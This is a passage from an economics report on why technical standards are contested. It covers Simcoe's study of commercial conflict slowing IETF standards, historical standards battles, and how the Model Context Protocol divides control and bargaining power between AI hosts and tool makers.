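Simcoe measures how much more standards slow down than non-standards documents as the commercial share rises. Comparing only commercial groups with academic ones would be misleading, because commercial groups may also work on harder problems. The non-standards documents serve as a control group with no conflict. They report experiments or give advice, such as a list of the problems that arise when vendors depart from a protocol. They often come from the same working groups as standards and go through the same publication process, but nobody has to comply with them, so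 firms have little reason to block them.

He estimates that each percentage point of commercial share adds 7.8 days. That share rose by about 30 points across the IETF over the period, so he concludes that commercialisation added about eight months to the time a typical standard took, with a margin of error from roughly four to eleven months.

This differs from the 179-day gap between the two averages. Some of that gap would exist without any conflict, because a standard has to be more exact than advice.

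### Was conflict the cause?

Simcoe estimated the effect in several ways, and the size varies a good deal:

| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.8 | 8 months |
| Only standards and non-standards documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 7 months |
| Only comparisons within the same working group | 5.4 | 5 months |
| Correcting for the choice of track | 12.3 | 12 months |
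| Standards alone, without the control group | 4.2 | 4 months |

The main rival explanation is technical complexity. Comparing documents within a single working group removes any difficulty that stays the same across that group's work, and the effect falls to 5.4 days. Complexity that affects only standards could still explain part of the remaining effect. For example, a standard has to work with products already on sale, which gets harder as the market grows, even if everyone cooperates.

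The pattern across layers of the internet fits the conflict explanation reasonably well. The effects were clearest in the applications and transport groups, near the top of the stack, where firms were launching new products in the 1990s. But these areas presumably also had the most technical uncertainty.

The evidence from patents is weaker. If firms were fighting over licence fees, the standards whose authors' employers held the most patents should have slowed the most relative to the control group. Simcoe found only a small effect, about 20 days for a typical difference in patent holdings, and the true effect could easily be zero. His measure was crude because it counted patents in related fields rather than those a standard needed.

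The eight-month estimate also depends on the control group. In the main estimate, standards slowed by about 4.5 days per percentage point, while non-standards documents sped up by 3.3 days. Adding the two assumes, perhaps correctly, that standards would also have sped up if there had been no conflict. Standards themselves probably took only four or five months longer in more commercial groups.

Authors can also change tracks. If a draft runs into fierce opposition, they may stop seeking a standard and publish it as an informational document, which would put some of the most contested drafts in the control group. One naming protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before it was published as an informational document. Simcoe corrected for this using the wording of each first draft. IETF standards use capitalised words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD" to set requirements, so a first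 draft full of them was probably meant to be a standard. With this correction, the effect rises to 12.3 days. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that switching tracks makes the effect of conflict look smaller than it is.

The main estimate excludes expired drafts, which were never published. They make up almost 40% of the sample and may include drafts that opponents blocked. When Simcoe included them in another version, commercial participation still slowed standards relative to the control group. However, this version assumes that every expired draft would eventually have been published.

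Later work makes that assumption look doubtful. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) studied how IETF authors decide whether to revise a draft, and estimated that only 60% of proposals were good enough to publish. Only a third of those survived review. So the expired drafts seem to be a mixture of bad ideas and good ones that their authors abandoned. The study also suggests that some of the delay is innocent, because authors need several rounds of comments to find out whether their idea is good. More experienced authors and those whose drafts attracted more attention learned this faster.

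Ganglmair and colleagues did not test whether commercial conflict causes delay, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2010 result. The evidence for that link still comes mainly from one study of one organisation. The study is careful and the effect has the same sign in every version, so it seems more likely than not that conflict slowed the IETF down, though the exact number of months is much less certain.

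A slower process is not necessarily worse. In earlier drafts of the paper, Simcoe found that standards that took longer also received more citations, while non-standards documents did not. The extra time may have improved the standards, or important standards may attract both arguments and citations. He also points out that users might even benefit from a delay if it smooths their transition, and that the IETF arguably handled a very difficult change well.

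### When side payments are costly

In the war of attrition model, firms can't compensate each other. In practice they often can, as they did in the 56K modem agreement described in the last section. In Simcoe's model, committee members keep improving their designs, and whoever has the best one at a given moment can offer the others concessions in return for their votes.

The key quantity is the share of a concession's cost that reaches the other side as a benefit, which Simcoe calls *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, a concession works like a cash transfer, so one that costs the winner €1 million gives the loser €1 million. If *γ* is 0.5, the winner has to give up €2 million to provide the same benefit. This might happen because the compromise makes the design clumsier, or because lawyers take months to write the licence.

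When *γ* is 1, the committee stops at the right time, which is when further improvement is no longer worth the wait. This holds however large the private benefits are, because the winner can compensate the others for agreeing. The committee also stops at the right time when there is no conflict, because nobody needs compensating. Delay becomes excessive only when there is conflict and concessions are costly.

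Standards bodies make it hard for firms to concede, partly on purpose. Farrell and Simcoe explain that firms that pay each other to agree on a standard might break competition law, since consumers seldom take part in the negotiations. Payments could also encourage firms to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to withdraw them. Firms can trade votes across committees instead, but the firm that votes first has to trust the other to return the favour.

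Simcoe could not observe concessions at the IETF, so he looked at who wrote each draft. University and non-profit authors usually work on only one or two standards. They have few patents to exchange and little influence in other committees, so they should have less to offer a large vendor. Relative to non-standards documents, their standards took about 156 days longer than those from purely commercial authors.

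This is the least secure of his main findings. Within a single working group, the difference falls to 92 days and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Academics may also differ from company engineers in other ways. They might care less about release dates, but that should have slowed their non-standards documents too, and there is no sign that it did. The evidence for the theory is therefore only suggestive, though the theory itself is persuasive.

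### Why agent protocols moved faster

Agent protocols have spread and matured in well under 774 days. OpenAI adopted MCP four months after Anthropic released it. IBM launched its own agent protocol and merged it into Google's A2A five months later, and A2A reached a stable version within a year. These times aren't strictly comparable with Simcoe's, which measure how long a committee took to agree on a draft, but the difference is large. Even so, it may not mean that the sponsors had little to fight about.

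Companies may have had little to fight about at first, because few had much invested in any way of connecting agents in early 2025. Farrell and Simcoe compare the timing to a commute just before rush hour, when leaving a little later means arriving much later. But starting early is also risky, because nobody knows what the standard will have to do. The internet's original addressing system, for example, was designed with far too few addresses.

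But impatience would produce the same speed. If a month's delay in this market mattered as much to the sponsors as five months elsewhere, *r* would be 50% a year instead of 10%. In the example above, with the winner getting double, the average wait would fall from 2.3 years to about five and a half months. The expected outcome would still be 0.53, with just as much of the value lost to delay. So sponsors with a large vested interest may still concede quickly. Something like this may have happened at the IETF, where standards submitted in 1998 took only 488 days on average. A former member of its steering group told Simcoe that network operators had urgently needed some of the standards from that period for their expansion plans.

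A leader could also explain it, because in the second equilibrium of Farrell and Simcoe's model the follower gives way at once, however much it loses by doing so. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, they list speed as a potential advantage of letting one powerful firm impose a standard, but add that the firm may not choose the best technology.

MCP seems closest to this pattern. It was already the usual way to connect tools when a foundation took it over, so no committee had to choose between MCP and a rival. The evidence from the IETF therefore does little to explain how MCP won. OpenAI's decision to adopt MCP also doesn't show how much the company gave up.

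One would look at the terms of each agreement to separate these explanations. If sponsors had little vested interest, they should have been willing to accept whichever design worked better, and changes should have gone in both directions. If a leader prevailed, the final text should have stayed close to what that firm was already shipping. If the sponsors were in a real contest but in a hurry, there should be signs of hard bargaining over a short period, such as concessions just before a merger.

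The IETF evidence is more relevant to what happens next, now that foundations manage changes to several of these protocols. The figure of 7.8 days does not carry over to them, because it depends on the suit-to-beard ratio varying between groups, and companies have written nearly all of the agent protocols from the beginning. Simcoe's choice of control group could carry over better. If a protocol's working groups publish both binding changes and optional guidance, researchers could compare how long each takes and whether the gap widens on subjects where members sell competing products.

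The argument about side payments also applies to agent protocols. Google and Stripe each back protocols at more than one of the five points in the Lisbon trip. Such companies can give way on one protocol in return for support on another, so they should find it easier to make concessions to each other and agree quickly. A hotel chain or a small software developer that cares about only one protocol has nothing similar to offer. It may have to choose between holding up the process, if the rules let it, and accepting what the larger firms have agreed.

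## How earlier contested standards were settled

Firms that expect a committee to go badly can try another way of getting a standard. Farrell and Simcoe describe four routes to compatibility:

| Route | Who decides | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market contest | Buyers, as they choose between rival products | Speed | Some buyers end up with a product that connects to very little |
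| Committee | Members, by consensus | Members compare technical quality | Delay or deadlock |
| A leader imposes a standard | A dominant firm, a large customer or a government | Speed, and someone willing to pay for a big change | The leader may choose what suits it |
| Converters | Each side separately | Nobody has to switch | The translation works badly, or a rival blocks it |

Converters here include "multi-homing", in which a user joins several incompatible systems, as shops do when they accept several kinds of payment card.

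A market contest can be slow because buyers may wait to see who wins. The announcement of the DIVX disc format, for example, temporarily slowed the adoption of DVD. A contest can also show that users don't need a single standard. Two incompatible mobile phone technologies, CDMA and TDMA, each kept a large share of the world market.

Leading firms tend to emerge where network effects are strong and it is expensive both to join several systems and to build a new one. A leader has some reason to choose good standards, since they make its own product more valuable, but it may also use standards to hold back competitors. Researchers disagree about which Intel did with USB. One study treats Intel's decision to give the technology away as efficient leadership. Another argues that Intel later delayed publishing details of USB 2.0 to gain an advantage over competitors. Both could be right, since they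 concern different decisions.

In the histories below, the parties often tried more than one route.

### Global communications

Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* compares four areas in which states might have wanted common rules: broadcasting, remote sensing (observing the ground from satellites), the radio spectrum and telecommunications. States agreed on rules in only two.

In broadcasting and remote sensing, a strong state could get what it wanted without anyone's agreement. A transmitter near a border reaches listeners on the other side whether or not their government likes it, and a satellite can photograph any country it passes over. In the game, the strong state's disagreement payoff *B* was about as high as its best payoff from an agreement. A weaker government might have wanted a right to refuse, but it had nothing to withhold. Krasner finds that where power was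 this uneven and states disagreed about basic principles, no international regime developed, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

Spectrum and telecommunications were different because many states could disrupt communications for others. Two stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, and an international call needs working equipment at both ends. Krasner treats spectrum before the 1970s and telecommunications before the 1980s as pure coordination problems, which states solved with little conflict.

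New technology then changed what states wanted and what they could do. The ITU gave each frequency to the first country that applied for it, which did little harm to latecomers while frequencies were plentiful. Satellites made this practice much more valuable to the countries that could launch them. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* describes the Bogotá Declaration of 1976, in which eight equatorial states claimed sovereignty over the space above their territory. Satellites that stay above one point on the ground have to orbit over the equator, so the claim would have given these states something to bargain with, but the states with space programmes rejected it.

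Krasner concludes that relative bargaining power decided such disputes. He still thinks institutions had some use, since every state would have been worse off without common rules. But he criticizes research that treats international rules mainly as a way to correct market failures, because it can explain how states reach the Pareto frontier but neglects how the gains are divided among them.

The argument would be circular if we judged a state's power by whether it won. The change over time is better evidence. The ITU managed spectrum both before and after the 1970s, so the choice of institution can't explain why spectrum became contentious. Growing demand might, even without a change in relative power, because a first-come rule hurts latecomers once frequencies run short.

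### The southern railways

Until 1886, most track in the American South was 5 feet wide, while nearly all the rest of the country used 4 feet 8½ inches. When freight crossed into the region, workers lifted each car with a steam hoist and swapped the wheeled frame underneath. The mismatched car then had to travel slowly and could tip over on curves. According to *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019), the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific railway spent $33,355 on these exchanges in 1885, or 21% of its net income. Converting its track cost about 1.6 times its annual spending on exchanges, so the change would pay for itself in under two years.

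Gross uses a small model of a border railway and an inland one to explain why the railways hadn't already converted. If only the border railway converts, the break in gauge moves to where the two lines meet, and freight going further inland still has to cross a break. If only the inland railway converts, its freight has to cross two breaks instead of one. Both gain if both convert. The model has two equilibria, one in which both railways convert and one in which neither does.

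Once the railways of the American South decided to change gauge, they had little to argue about, because most of them shared the old gauge and the rest of the country had already settled the new one. The main carriers could also meet through the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, a cartel that had fixed freight rates since 1875. Its members agreed to convert in July 1885 and worked out the details the following February. Starting on 31 May 1886, railway workers moved one rail inwards by three inches along 13,000 miles of track in about 36 hours.

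To find out who gained, Gross used the cartel's records of merchandise shipped between 1883 and 1890 on 52 routes, from four northern ports to 13 southern cities. He compared rail traffic with steamship traffic, which avoided the break in gauge, before and after the change on short and long routes. Swapping wheels cost as much on a short trip as on a long one, so the change should have helped the railways most on short routes.

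On the shorter routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56%, while on the longer ones it fell from 23% to 19%, a drop that could be due to chance. The gain faded at roughly 700 to 750 miles. But total traffic grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. Gross could track 468 freight rates from March 1886 to July 1887, and the few that changed rose slightly.

The railways seem to have kept most of the savings and taken business from the steamship companies, while shippers got a better service at the old price. Investors apparently expected this. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, which connected the South to other regions, had returned 17 percentage points more than the movement of other railway shares would predict. Shares in railways in the interior showed no such jump.

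The steamship companies belonged to the same cartel, but the railways didn't need their consent to move a rail. The cartel's revenue pool may have reduced the steamship companies' losses, since carriers that exceeded their allotted share of traffic had to hand over some of the extra income. Any such help was brief, because Congress banned pooling in February 1887.

These results cover only merchandise from northern ports, and four years may be too short for cheaper transport to increase total trade. Even so, the evidence on who kept the gains is fairly strong. Gross also argues that the cartel made the conversion possible, because competing railways would have had to pass their savings on to shippers and could not have recovered the cost. That claim is harder to establish, because the Illinois Central and the Mobile & Ohio, both outside the cartel, had already converted in 1881 and 1885,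 and Gross accepts that the rest of the South might have followed eventually.

An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*, estimated that without the cartel the railways would have passed on nearly 70% of the savings. If the Cincinnati line had kept the remaining 30% or so, it could have recovered its costs in five to six years, based on the figures above.

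### OSI and TCP/IP

The contest over how to connect computer networks took much longer. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) traces Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) to a late-1970s plan for a comprehensive set of networking standards. ISO developed it with the ITU's committee on telephones and telegraphs, through delegations from national standards bodies. Its backers included the national post and telephone administrations, as Bucknall and colleagues note. OSI offered these administrations and governments a formal say in how networks worked. Governments have no such role in the IETF, which maintained the rival protocols.

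The US Department of Defense funded the research that produced TCP/IP. The researchers needed to connect networks that worked very differently, including radio and satellite links, and they published their specifications in September 1981. The department turned off the old protocol on its own network, ARPANET, on 1 January 1983. So TCP/IP got its first users partly because the department imposed it, although universities later adopted it by choice.

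The IETF expected a proposal to come with working software, which its authors then improved through use, while the OSI committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone built them. The OSI specifications grew more complicated as the committees reconciled competing interests. By the early 1990s, many of these committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP. The web then brought in many new users, and American and European mandates for OSI faded. A few parts of OSI survived, such as the X.509 certificates that websites still use to prove their identity.

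Bucknall and colleagues give good reasons to think that OSI's complexity hurt it. But TCP/IP also had a head start among people who needed a network, and network effects could explain much of its success. The group with the working software also had the early users, so this one case can't show that working software beats design by committee.

The camps also overlapped more than the story suggests. In 1992 the IETF needed a successor to its original addressing system, and one candidate was CLNP, an OSI protocol. In a mailing-list message headed *OSI*, Crocker (2013), who had served on the IETF's steering group, disputes Russell's account of what happened next. He thinks CLNP had a reasonable chance until the board overseeing internet architecture selected it before members had finished comparing the options. In his view, the choice brought to a head their long frustration with how the board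 used its authority. At a meeting that year, the computer scientist David Clark gave the IETF a motto that begins "We reject: kings, presidents and voting".

The contest between OSI and TCP/IP lasted about 15 years, from the first plan for OSI to its collapse. People who had built on TCP/IP kept the value of their work, and the telephone administrations lost the formal role that OSI would have given them. The governments that backed OSI could require it in their purchasing rules, but they didn't control what most network users were already running.

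### 56K modems

US Robotics and the group around Rockwell both wanted to supply the next generation of modems to households and the internet providers they dialled into. A household got the higher speed only if its provider used the same modem design, so one might expect the providers in each town to settle on whichever design was ahead.

In *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War* (2006), Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman tested whether internet providers competing for the same local callers chose the same modem design. They found that the more of a provider's competitors had chosen a design, the less likely the provider was to choose it. Offering the other design presumably helped a provider stand out, and customers who already owned that kind of modem had fewer providers to choose from.

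This result departs from the two-firm game, which assumes that everyone gains from matching. The modem makers did want a common standard, or came to want one, but the providers who bought from them had a reason to split the market. Farrell and Simcoe cite the same study as evidence that the contest also delayed consumer adoption, so both makers were probably losing sales while it lasted.

The ITU agreed on its compromise, V.90, in early 1998, about a year after the first products went on sale. Greenstein and Rysman, in *Coordination costs and standard setting*, argue that the usual model of a standards war is misleading for this case. They examine how events in the market and the talks at the ITU may have affected each other.

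Both camps gained a larger market from V.90, and consumers could stop worrying about which modem to buy. Internet providers lost a way to distinguish themselves from competitors. Neither camp could expect the market to settle the contest in its favor, which may be why a committee that often took years reached agreement in one. The modem makers may also have been in a hurry because they had to keep releasing new products.

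### OOXML and OpenDocument

In 2007, Microsoft faced efforts to curtail governments' use of proprietary formats for public documents (Directions on Microsoft, 2007). Most of those documents were in Microsoft's formats. Sun Microsystems had already taken a rival format, OpenDocument, through ISO to become an international standard, and OpenDocument's supporters stood to win customers if governments began to insist on such standards. Microsoft wanted the same status for its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML).

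Microsoft first took OOXML to Ecma, a European standards body, which approved it and sent it to ISO under a fast-track procedure. The *DIS 29500 “Office Open XML” Fact Sheet*, written by opponents, urged national standards bodies to vote against OOXML, partly because OpenDocument already covered the same use.

Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007) reports that OOXML failed its first ballot, which closed on 2 September after five months. To pass, a proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes could be negative. Microsoft's *Strong Global Support for Open XML as It Enters Final Phase* (2007) announced that 74% of all qualified votes were in favour, which implies 26% were against, one percentage point over the limit.

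According to EDRi's *OOXML*, the standards bodies of New Zealand and France suggested that ISO compromise by publishing OOXML as a technical report, which would have less standing than an international standard but would give countries more time to work on it. ISO continued with its original plan. It had received 3,500 comments with the first ballot, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with them. Microsoft's *Narrative of the ISO/IEC DIS 29500 BRM meeting* counts 1,014 accepted responses and praises the spirit of cooperation. That is about 200 a day, so the delegates can't have discussed most of them in depth.

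Countries then had until 29 March to change their votes. The final count among participating members was 24 in favour, 8 against and 9 abstaining (BetaNews, *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval*). Abstentions didn't count, so OOXML had 75% of the vote. If three of the 24 had voted against, OOXML would have failed again. OpenDoc Society's *News flash* (2008) called the result the very minimum of support, a slight exaggeration. ISO (2008) put the negative share of all votes at 14%, well below the limit.

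FFII, which campaigned against OOXML, accused Microsoft of "committee stuffing" in several countries and said that ministers had interfered. BetaNews also mentions a controversy over whether some countries' votes reflected their delegations' wishes. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the result, but ISO reported that their appeals did not get enough support.

The process took about a year from the start of the first ballot. Microsoft's format became an ISO standard and OpenDocument remained one, so ISO had two standards for the same job. Most word processors could convert between rival formats, though often imperfectly.

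ISO approved a standard without settling which format people would use. That makes sense if both sides mainly wanted the approval itself, because governments were starting to require it. The sponsor of an agent protocol could have a similar reason to seek a formal body's approval, even if rival protocols already had it.

### The standards nobody fought over

Most of these cases are famous because people fought over them, so they may be a poor guide to ordinary standards. Biddle, White and Woods (2010), in *How Many Standards in a Laptop?*, identified 251 interoperability standards in a modern laptop and thought the true number was much higher. Farrell and Simcoe give a range of 250 to 500. Consortia had developed 44% of the 251, formal standards bodies 36% and single companies 20%. Most computer users have heard of at most a handful of these standards. Farrell and Simcoe suspect that economists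 have paid too much attention to standards wars and dominant firms, perhaps because these fit familiar models of competition.

This is a good reason not to expect a battle over every agent protocol. But the laptop study doesn't show how many standards were pure coordination problems. Biddle, who was also standards counsel at Intel, and his co-authors recorded who developed each standard and its licensing terms, but did not study how the developers reached agreement. Wi-Fi and USB are in most laptops, and both involved commercial conflict. The count also leaves out failures, because a deadlocked committee produces no standard to count.

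The licensing terms suggest that private benefits may be common even among quiet standards. Of the 197 standards whose terms Biddle and colleagues assessed, 75% came under rules that let patent owners charge "reasonable and non-discriminatory" fees, and 22% were royalty free. Many owners may never have charged anything, but they could still have gained from having their technology chosen.

Obscure standards can also be contested. Yates and Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting* describes a dispute over specifications for steel rails around 1900. Critics thought that steel makers dominated the American committee, and called its proposal a lenient "Manufacturers' Specification". The chairman replied that the other engineers had been too busy to attend meetings. The committee's parent body became the independent American Society for Testing Materials in 1902, and then adopted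 a rule that producers could never outnumber consumers and independent experts combined. Sellers and buyers wanted different things from a single standard, a conflict that a game between two sponsors of rival designs leaves out.

The cases differ in two ways that might explain why some were quiet and others were not:

| Case | Had the parties built on different designs? | Could those who stood to lose block the result? | Conflict |
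|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum before the 1970s | Rarely | Often, but few stood to lose | Little |
| Spectrum afterwards | Yes | Sometimes | A lot |
| Southern railways | No, most shared one gauge | No | Little |
| OSI and TCP/IP | Yes, more so each year | No | A lot, over many years |
| 56K modems | Yes | Yes | A lot, but briefly |
| OOXML | Yes | Once, in the first ballot | A lot |

Differences between the parties' investments fit the pattern best. The total amount invested seems to matter less, since the southern railways had thousands of miles of track in the wrong gauge and still converted without much argument. They all had roughly the same problem, so the new gauge gave none of them much advantage over the others. These few chosen cases can't prove a general rule, but they are consistent with the theory's emphasis on *D* and with Krasner's comparison of spectrum over time.

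The harm from failing to agree is a weaker guide. According to Simcoe and Watson, a split does the most damage when network effects are strong, users want similar things, and money already spent makes it hard to translate between standards or switch together later. Yet even where a split was inefficient, they often found parties who opposed coordinating on any particular standard.

When a standard is adopted with little conflict, the parties may have agreed, or those with the most to lose may have had no power to block it. The railway conversion, for example, went smoothly partly because the steamship companies and the shippers had no say in it.

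Like the southern railways, the early adopters of MCP probably had little invested in a rival design. The contest over checkout protocols looks more like the one over modems. Shops and shoppers, who may be closer to the southern shippers, would benefit from a common protocol, but their share of the savings will depend on whether the firms that run it have to compete for their business.

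## Tool use: what the Model Context Protocol settles and what it leaves to the host

MCP may have spread with little conflict, but it still divides work between hosts and tool makers, and some of that work brings control over customers. In the flight search, for example, the traveller types her request into a host, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and the owner of the flight database runs an MCP server. The host contains a separate connector, called a client, for each server it uses.

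### A flight search, step by step

The host opens the connection to each server. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host also manages permissions and keeps the full conversation, while each server gets only the information it needs and can't inspect the others. A flight-booking server, for example, may receive a traveller's route and dates but not their request for a hotel. MCP doesn't specify which servers a host must accept, so one host may let users add any server while another offers only reviewed ones.

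The client then sends a `tools/list` message to find out what the server can do. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a machine-readable list of the inputs it takes, which for a flight search might be two airports and a date. Servers should list their tools in the same order every time so that hosts can store the list, but no rule covers the order of tools from competing servers. Two servers may use the same name for a tool, in which case the host has to tell the two tools apart.

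Next, the model picks a tool by comparing the descriptions with the request. The specification calls tools "model-controlled", but the host decides which descriptions the model sees and what instructions come with them. If the host connects two flight databases, the choice may depend on how each owner worded its description, how the developer trained the model, and any preference the host adds. A traveller who sees only the answer can't tell which of these affected the choice.

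Before sending a tool call, the host may ask the user for permission. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification recommends, but doesn't require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. A draft overview from the MCP project is stricter, telling hosts to get explicit consent before using any tool, but it also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Each host therefore sets its own defaults. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, ChatGPT users have been able to choose whether apps ask every time, before making any change, or only before important changes. Administrators set the defaults for business accounts.

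Servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, which could help a host decide when to ask the user for approval. But a host has to treat these labels as untrusted unless it trusts the server, and each host decides which servers to trust.

The client then sends the call with the tool's name and inputs. If the server needs more information, such as the number of bags, it can ask, and the client repeats the call with the traveller's answer. Hosts may add their own details. OpenAI's *Reference* lists an anonymised user ID, an anonymised conversation ID and a rough location among the data ChatGPT can attach. These fields are part of OpenAI's extensions, not the shared protocol.

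The server returns text, structured data or both. If the date was in the past, it returns an error that the model can use to correct the request and try again. MCP specifies the format of the reply but not what the traveller sees. The host could show her all 40 flights, or the model could mention only two.

The specification recommends that hosts log tool calls, such as the flight search, for audit, but it doesn't specify how long to keep the logs or who can read them. The flight database can log the calls it receives, but only the host can log them alongside the conversation and the calls to every other tool.

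New America's *AI Agents and Memory* warns that users can't easily review or delete what an agent remembers. It attributes part of the problem to MCP, which it says spreads memory across services. The concern about visibility seems fair, but under the current specification the problem seems to come mainly from the host, which keeps the conversation and determines what to remember and whether to show it to the user.

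### What the 2026 version changed

Before July 2026, a client and server began with a handshake and could then share a session, which let the server connect one request to the next. The current version drops both (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Every request now carries the information needed to handle it, so a company can spread requests across many copies of its server. To keep track of something like a half-finished booking, a server gives the model a reference number, which the model sends back with the next call.

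This change looks close to pure coordination. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare all praised it in the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Although they compete in cloud computing, they all want servers that are easier to run at scale. Developers who relied on sessions have to rewrite their servers, but this doesn't obviously favour one host over another.

The decision to phase out a feature called Sampling is less neutral. Sampling let a server request writing or analysis from the host's model, so tool makers could use AI without their own access to a model. The maintainers now advise tool makers to connect directly to a model provider. A commentary published by the Agentic AI Foundation supports MCP's narrower scope but acknowledges that the change could make tools less portable. Small tool makers may also have to pay for model use that used to go through the host,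 and the company they pay may be the one that owns the host. The change matters little if few servers used Sampling.

In November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers announced in its *Posts* that they would publish a new version every six months, with the next due on 30 March 2027. Deprecated features will keep working for at least twelve months.

### Gains and costs

The main software kits for MCP get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release announcement. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so the figure is a better measure of activity than of the number of users. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 170,000 tools. At that scale, even small choices about who controls a step can affect many businesses.

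| | Main gains | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Large model companies with their own hosts | Many tools without a custom connection to each | Competitors can reach the same tools |
| Tool makers | One server can reach many hosts | Less direct contact with customers, and easier to replace |
| Rival model makers | Access to tools built for larger companies | They still have to win users and match features outside the standard |
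| Users | More tools in one place, and a better chance of keeping them after changing hosts | Little view of why the host chose a tool or what it recorded |

Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, said in the release announcement that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Those queries still count as use of its product, and some might not have happened without agents. But when a person reads the results in a host, a tool maker like Honeycomb has fewer chances to show what else it sells or why its results are better than a competitor's.

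### Why competitors adopted Anthropic's protocol

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft may have adopted MCP simply because they needed a common way to connect models to tools and one already existed. OpenAI had introduced its own plugins in 2023 and later dropped them, so by March 2025 it probably had little left to protect. A rival protocol would have forced tool makers to support two designs or choose between them. Tina Schuchman, a Microsoft vice-president, gave much the same reason in the July announcement, writing that MCP had let Microsoft's agent platform grow "from dozens of integrations to thousands".

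Adopters also gained a say in the design. An OpenAI employee is one of MCP's core maintainers, and Amazon contributed an extension for long-running tasks. This made a competitor's protocol less risky to accept, since Anthropic could not easily change it to suit itself.

The bargaining explanation instead concerns the relationship between hosts and tool makers. A shared protocol makes tools cheaper for hosts and easier to replace. Suppose a host runs a million flight searches a year and would have to spend €50,000 on programming to connect a new database. Its current supplier can charge up to 5 cents more per search than an equally good competitor before switching would pay for itself within a year. If MCP cuts the cost of connecting to €1,000, that premium falls to 0.1 cents.

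Some adopters are fairly open about this change in position. One is Block, the payments company behind the agent Goose. Andrew Harvard, a design engineer there, wrote in a statement published by Model Context Protocol (2026) that MCP works by "making apps pluggable components within agents". Block expects people to work through one trusted agent instead of moving between separate apps. If that happens, whoever owns the agent will have the main relationship with the customer.

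Easy connections also help tool makers, who can add a new host with little extra work. The side that is harder to replace should gain more. A host with hundreds of millions of users can choose among several flight databases, each of which has few substitutes for that host.

The two explanations are therefore compatible. The companies that own hosts seem to get little private benefit *D* from any particular plug, because they all get cheaper tools whichever one they share. The conflict is between hosts and tool makers over who keeps the savings. The southern railways likewise agreed easily and then kept most of the savings.

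The specification leaves many choices to the host, which fits the bargaining explanation but doesn't prove it. The designers wanted servers to be "extremely easy to build", so they put the complicated work in the host. They might have done this even if no host owner had wanted an advantage. Prices would be better evidence, because if hosts are winning the bargain, tool makers' fees should fall as MCP spreads, or hosts should start charging tool makers for access.

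### Does an open protocol limit the host's power?

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) argue in *Going Headless?* that hosts keep their power over tool makers even when the protocol is open. Their argument draws on the idea of platform envelopment, in which one platform absorbs another's function by offering it to users they share. They write about specialised AI products for fields such as law and accounting, but much of the argument applies to a flight database too.

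Hydari and Muzaffar write, "The interface is portable; the economic position may not be." For example, a host could build its own flight search, or keep the outside database but steer the model towards another. Even if it does neither, it can observe which tools people ask for, where those tools fail and which results users accept, and use this to improve its own products. MCP doesn't prevent any of this, and the host needs no contract with the tool maker to do it.

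There is good evidence that hosts can steer users. In *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), OpenAI offered developers of outside apps access to more than 800 million ChatGPT users. It said ChatGPT would suggest apps during conversations and might display apps more prominently if they met higher standards of design and functionality. Ranking apps by quality is reasonable, but OpenAI decides which apps meet those standards.

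Under the current guidance in *Add UI to your MCP server*, OpenAI also approves checkout by outside companies only for physical goods, unless it has enabled another category. The Lisbon hotel would therefore need OpenAI's permission before its plugin could offer checkout for a room, even if its server fully followed MCP.

It is harder to show that hosts favour their own tools. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again*, published in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, points to a service OpenAI launched in March 2025 that runs the agent on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's own web search can run there too, while a call to another company's MCP server has to travel out and back. This should make the built-in tools faster, although a short delay might not matter to someone booking a flight. Hosts could reduce the difference by letting tool makers run MCP servers in the same cloud as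 the agent.

The newsletter compares this risk with Android. Anyone can use Android's code, but phone makers that wanted Google's apps had to preinstall all of them and accept some Google services as defaults. The EU fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018 over these practices, and Google appealed. The comparison is useful because Google's power came from its apps rather than the open code. But it only shows what a powerful host could do, and the newsletter finds that the AI companies have a good record so far of sharing improvements to MCP.

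A host could weaken a group of tools by changing what they can do, which is less visible than removing them. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe a precedent. In 2019, Google announced new rules for Chrome extensions. Ad blockers would still be allowed, but instead of inspecting and stopping requests as they happened, they would have to declare a limited number of blocking rules in advance. Google gave security and performance as its reasons, and developers disagree about how much blocking ability they lost. Google also sells advertising, so it had an interest in the outcome whatever its reasons were.

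One limit on copying is that the major AI companies exclude business customers' data from training by default, as Hydari and Muzaffar acknowledge, though the companies can still see which tools people use. Hosts also can't take over everything they would like to. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025 with a small fee for merchants on each sale. It now recommends that merchants handle payment on their own websites, and payment inside ChatGPT remains a private test for selected marketplaces. OpenAI may have had several reasons for the change, but its huge audience was evidently not enough to make checkout inside ChatGPT the norm.

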